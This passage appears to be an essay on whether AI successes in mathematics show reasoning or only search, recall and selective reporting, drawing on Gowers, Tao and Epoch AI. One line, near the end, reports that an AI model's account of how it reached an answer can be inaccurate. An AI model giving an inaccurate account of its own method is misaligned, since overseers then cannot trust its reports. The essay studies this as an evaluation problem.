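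Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, which was his aim. But good replies can be evidence of intelligence without defining it, and a machine that can't exist doesn't weaken that evidence. A system that succeeds on enough new cases must be using some method more compact than a table.

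Correct sums can come from a stored table or from a general method. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and each extra digit multiplies its size by 100. The method taught in school fits on a page and works for numbers of any length. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines a score that reflects this difference. For a table, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, divided by the number of bits needed to store them. A table of 1,000 ten-bit answers scores about 0.001, and a table of a million such answers scores about 0.000002.

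In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson describes the view that if a compact program passed the Turing test, we could explain its success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this view extremely interesting but is reluctant to say whether such a program would have a mind.

A program's compactness is not enough to show that it reasons. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program succeeded because people were not trying to expose it. A proof checker, by contrast, tests every step, so success in mathematics is much better evidence of reasoning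 than success in casual conversation.

### What each kind of output rules out

The table compares four kinds of mathematical output with three ways of producing them that need little understanding.

| Output | Lucky guess | Recalled whole | Long search against a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer to a published problem | Possible | Possible | Possible if the answer is easy to check |
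| Numerical answer to a new problem | Possible | No | Possible if the answer is easy to check |
| Checked proof of a known theorem | No | Possible | Possible |
| Checked proof of an open problem | No | No | Possible |

A solver can be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs, so a high score on answers can be a poor guide to its proofs. In 2025, Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a combined score of 88 percent on three contests that ask only for a final answer. On that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs, the model scored 12 or 21 percent depending on the prompt, and its best single attempt at a problem earned 3 points out of 7. Most of its first responses stated an answer with no justification. The olympiad's problems are also harder, so the gap doesn't only reflect the difference between answers and proofs. Today's models write far better proofs.

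A checked proof can't be a guess, because a random string of symbols has practically no chance of forming a series of valid steps. But a solver can recall parts of a proof even when the problem is new. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a rule that joins cities by roads so that every city is reachable and no roads cross. The rule that works produces a Gabriel graph. Probably none of the contestants had heard of Gabriel graphs, but they appeared in language models' training data. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that runs several copies at once, got further with the idea than earlier models, although its proof wrongly assumed a finite number of cities. Epoch AI attributed this progress more to the model's background knowledge than to any ability to find new methods.

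Problems can also be listed as open by mistake. On Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of these had been solved years earlier. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that many of the first AI "solutions" to Erdős problems consisted of noticing an answer already in the literature. This is useful, but it is literature search. By the time he wrote, in May, literature search no longer explained everything he had seen. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had just produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

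None of the four kinds of output rules out a long search. Lean accepts a proof whether it came on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth, and the file looks the same either way.

### What has to come with the output

To judge a search, we need facts that the proof doesn't contain. In his lecture on the aims of mathematics, Tao turned the claim that AI can do mathematics into a template with blanks: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some rate of success and some level of quality. Headlines usually fill in one or two of these blanks. Tao complains that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the overlap with earlier literature.

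In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The missing number could change the picture completely. Here are three invented possibilities, each with ten solutions and $2,000 spent on every problem tried:

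| Problems tried | Success rate | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 |

Google DeepMind published how many open Erdős problems AlphaProof Nexus attempted, as well as how many it solved. It solved nine of 353, so a headline could accurately report either nine successes or 344 failures.

A single answer can also be the result of selection. When the group MathArena tested models on the olympiad, it had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and then compare them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Only the winner went to the human judges. A reader who saw only that solution would not know about the other 31. In MathArena's earlier work, selecting solutions this way had almost doubled models' scores.

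Human help is harder to measure. First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research problems, ran its first round in February. Entrants' models solved more than half of the ten problems, but Quanta Magazine reports that they did so "with varying levels of autonomy", so the figure doesn't show what the models could do alone. The second round was more informative because its conditions were controlled. Mathematicians chose the ten problems in advance, so the failures counted too, and Tao reports a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

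A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean low ability. A mathematician who proves one great theorem and fails at 99 others is a great mathematician, and we don't see her success rate because failures aren't published. The same rate can also come from two very different kinds of ability. Suppose two systems each solve 10 problems out of 1,000. When rerun, one solves the same ten, so it has a reliable ability that covers a few problems. The other solves a different ten because it has a small chance of solving each of many. Rerunning a system on a problem it has already solved would show which kind of ability it has, and this takes little work compared with finding a new theorem.

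### High scores and uneven abilities

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 2 percent before OpenAI's o3 and 40.7 percent for 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports a best score of 94 percent by September 2026.

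A score of 94 percent leaves little room to distinguish the best models from each other, and the benchmark covers only problems with known answers. Epoch AI has created a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from unsolved research questions that mathematicians care about.

Many mathematicians describe AI's ability as jagged, meaning it is far above human level on some tasks and surprisingly poor on others that look no harder. Epoch AI's interview *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* focuses on this unevenness. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter writes that models could solve problems that take people years of study to approach, but frequently made mistakes in basic logic. He says this is completely unlike what he sees in his students.

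Vatter's example from the 2025 olympiad shows how a score can hide that difference. Two AI systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which tied them for 27th place with 46 students. Those students also had nearly full marks on the first five problems and at most one point on the last. Judged by marks alone, the models looked like very talented teenagers. According to Epoch AI, experts had rated that year's first five problems as unusually easy, so the contest was unlikely to separate strong solvers from one another.

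Language models' mathematical ability may not stay uneven, and one argument that it is uneven has already weakened. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models could not yet be better than everyone at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would already have produced a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI released 722 papers at once. The release does not prove that models are now better at everything, since they could have produced the papers by being very good at a few things, but we can no longer cite a lack of results as evidence that they are not.

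### Does it matter how AI gets its results?

For some purposes, results may be all that matters. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include building better AI, because developers can test whether a new system outperforms the old one. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. The uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but the same production line might soon enrich it to that level.

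If AI could pass any clear test, the consequences would be enormous regardless of what was going on inside it, so this argument does not depend on whether Claude understood the proof.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence than it seems about AI's ability in other testable work, because some tests take much longer than others. If a system needs 1,000 attempts and each test takes a minute, it will finish in about 17 hours. If each test takes a week, as a trial of a new way to train AI might, it will need about 19 years, unless it can run many tests at once. An expert, Levent Alpöge, also chose the direction of the Riemann proof. The proof is therefore good evidence of what AI can do with quick tests and expert guidance, but weaker evidence of what it can do when either is missing.

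Other people look for abilities that no verifier can score. When Epoch AI assessed Grok 4 in 2025, it listed three important abilities it could not measure: making interesting conjectures, generalizing existing results, and applying techniques from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. A computer can check that 7,919 and 104,729 are primes that add up to 112,648. It could also produce millions of other true statements, but Lean could not identify the few worth knowing.

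Tao, like David Bessis, thinks that a solved problem used to be a rough sign of new ideas but may stop being one if developers train AI heavily to solve problems. He considers theory building at least as important as problem solving.

AI has since produced evidence on some items on Epoch AI's list. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture by applying tools from number theory to a question about points in a plane, which is the third item. When a user asked Claude for the whole Riemann hypothesis, it decided to pursue a weaker result about zeta zeros, a modest example of choosing a question. There is much less evidence that AI can make conjectures that shape a field.

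These unscored abilities matter more than Yudkowsky's argument does for deciding whether AI reasons less well than people, because a system could pass every test we can write and still lack them. But because no test measures these abilities, anyone who says AI has poor mathematical judgment is relying mostly on impressions.

### Gowers's test

Gowers tried to make such impressions more exact. In his August essay, written a few days after OpenAI's ten results, he singled out two of them. One was the first non-sofic group, an infinite system of symmetries that finite shuffles can't imitate closely. The other concerned how many points we can join in pairs, using *k* colors, before a single-color triangle becomes unavoidable. OpenAI showed that this number grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Gowers had once worked on that problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

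Most of the famous AI results at that point were examples or counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explained why this might matter. A proof has to cover every case, but a counterexample is a single object, so looking for one gives you "permission to keep guessing until you have it".

Gowers thinks this is too simple, partly because it is hard to separate finding an example from proving a theorem. Vinogradov's theorem says that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Strictly speaking, it asserts that there is a number beyond which this always holds, but nobody would say that Vinogradov found an example. Proving an ordinary theorem also involves looking for things, such as an intermediate statement that is true and strong enough to complete the proof.

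He suggests that models do well when the best approach is to try many ideas, which need not be very new, until one works. They know a huge amount of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. Some ways of finding examples suit this style, such as going through a stock of standard ones or picking an object at random. Others depend on judging partial progress. For example, a mathematician might start with a rough guess, work out why it fails, and use that to make a better one.

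Gowers calls this sense of progress a "nose". It narrows the search, as good judgment does in chess, and raw speed is a poor substitute. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, with ten plausible options at each. Someone who can tell which eight to ignore at each step has 4,096 routes left instead of a trillion. A solver that lacks this sense but is a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time.

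The evidence that models lacked a good sense of which approaches were promising in August is mostly anecdotal. Gowers found that GPT-5.6 Pro often suggested approaches that seemed less promising once he had thought about them. It also repeatedly reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded like progress at first but no longer did after five times. He notes that experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decided that a colleague with the right small hint could have found it. More systematic evidence comes from AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts, which often just restated the problem.

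He also suggests why models might be slow to develop a nose for which direction to try. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so models are rarely exposed to how people choose between directions, and a model that can run a huge search has less need for that skill. But he does not rule out models developing it within a year or two.

A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince Gowers. In the card game SET, each card has four features, and each feature has three possible values. The cap-set problem asks how many cards you can lay out without a matching trio when each card has *n* features. Earlier work had shown only that the largest such layout contains at most slightly less than 1/*n* of all the cards. The new proof showed that this share shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Gowers says the method was utterly different from anything he had thought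 of trying, and mathematicians rushed to find other uses for it. He wants AI to find methods that are "new and surprising" but later come to seem "beautiful and natural", and that a solver would be unlikely to find by accident.

This is a better test than difficulty alone, because a lucky accident rarely looks natural afterward. But it relies on the surprise of experts, who may not know of an older argument that the model has read. Gowers admits that we could never be sure a model had done the deep thinking itself. The test also takes time because it requires hindsight.

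The results since August include two candidates. The code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was new, but Dana Moshkovitz called it bizarre, which is nearly the opposite of the naturalness Gowers asks for. The Riemann proof is the stronger candidate, since Alpöge found Claude's suggested number of theta lifts both astonishing and natural. But that is the judgment of one person who helped find the proof, and other experts would have to understand the argument before they could agree.

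### Tests that would tell us more

Researchers don't have to wait for hindsight. Several experiments would add information that a finished proof lacks, and most of them are possible now.

One way to learn more is to give both systems the same budget. If one proved a theorem for $50 and the other for $50,000, we can give each $50 for the next ten problems. Better still, we can measure how the computation grows with the size of the problem. Aaronson's example is that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. A person sees this at once, but the logic-solving programs of the time, given the same facts as a long formula, would try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of pigeons. If doubling the size of the problem barely changes the number of steps, the solver has probably found the reason, whereas if it squares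 the number of steps, the solver is searching.

Altered problems are most useful when the alteration changes the answer. Dominoes can't cover a checkerboard that has lost two opposite corners, and this puzzle appears many times in models' training data. If the missing corners are instead at two ends of the same side, the dominoes fit, because three cover the shortened row and four cover each of the others. A model that still answers "impossible" is recalling the answer to the original puzzle. After a system produces a valid proof, researchers could also give it a batch of similar statements, some true and some false, without saying which. A solver that understands why the proof needs each assumption should be able to sort many of them without working through each from scratch.

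To test whether a method transfers, researchers could give one copy of a model a proof and a new problem that the same method would solve, and give another copy only the problem. The difference between their success rates would measure how much the proof helped. The main threat to this experiment is that the second copy may already know the method from published work. Gowers suggests studying weaker models that have been partly shielded from the mathematical literature. We would learn less about the best systems this way, but we would have a much clearer idea of what the models had worked out for themselves.

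Mathematicians can question an AI system about its proof, as in an oral exam. Tao complains that current AI tools, especially companies' private models, are opaque about how they solve problems. A written explanation supplied with the proof is just more output that the system may have learned to produce. Unscripted questions are harder to prepare for. Shieber calculates that no table of stored replies could handle even half a minute of them, and an expert who checks the answers will be harder to impress than Weizenbaum's secretary. The system's explanation may still be wrong about how it found the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition was. An examiner should therefore care more about whether the system can defend and adapt each step than about whether it accurately describes how it found the proof.

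Comparing error patterns requires a better set of problems than most contests offer, since nearly everyone failed the same question at the 2025 olympiad. Error consistency can't be measured on theorems that no human has proved. But experts could rate how hard they expect each problem to be, and explain why, before any system tries it. If a model's failures then followed the ratings, the same things would be hard for it as for people. If it failed problems that experts thought routine and solved ones they thought hopeless, researchers could look for what the failures have in common. Companies would have to publish the problems their systems did not solve to make this possible.
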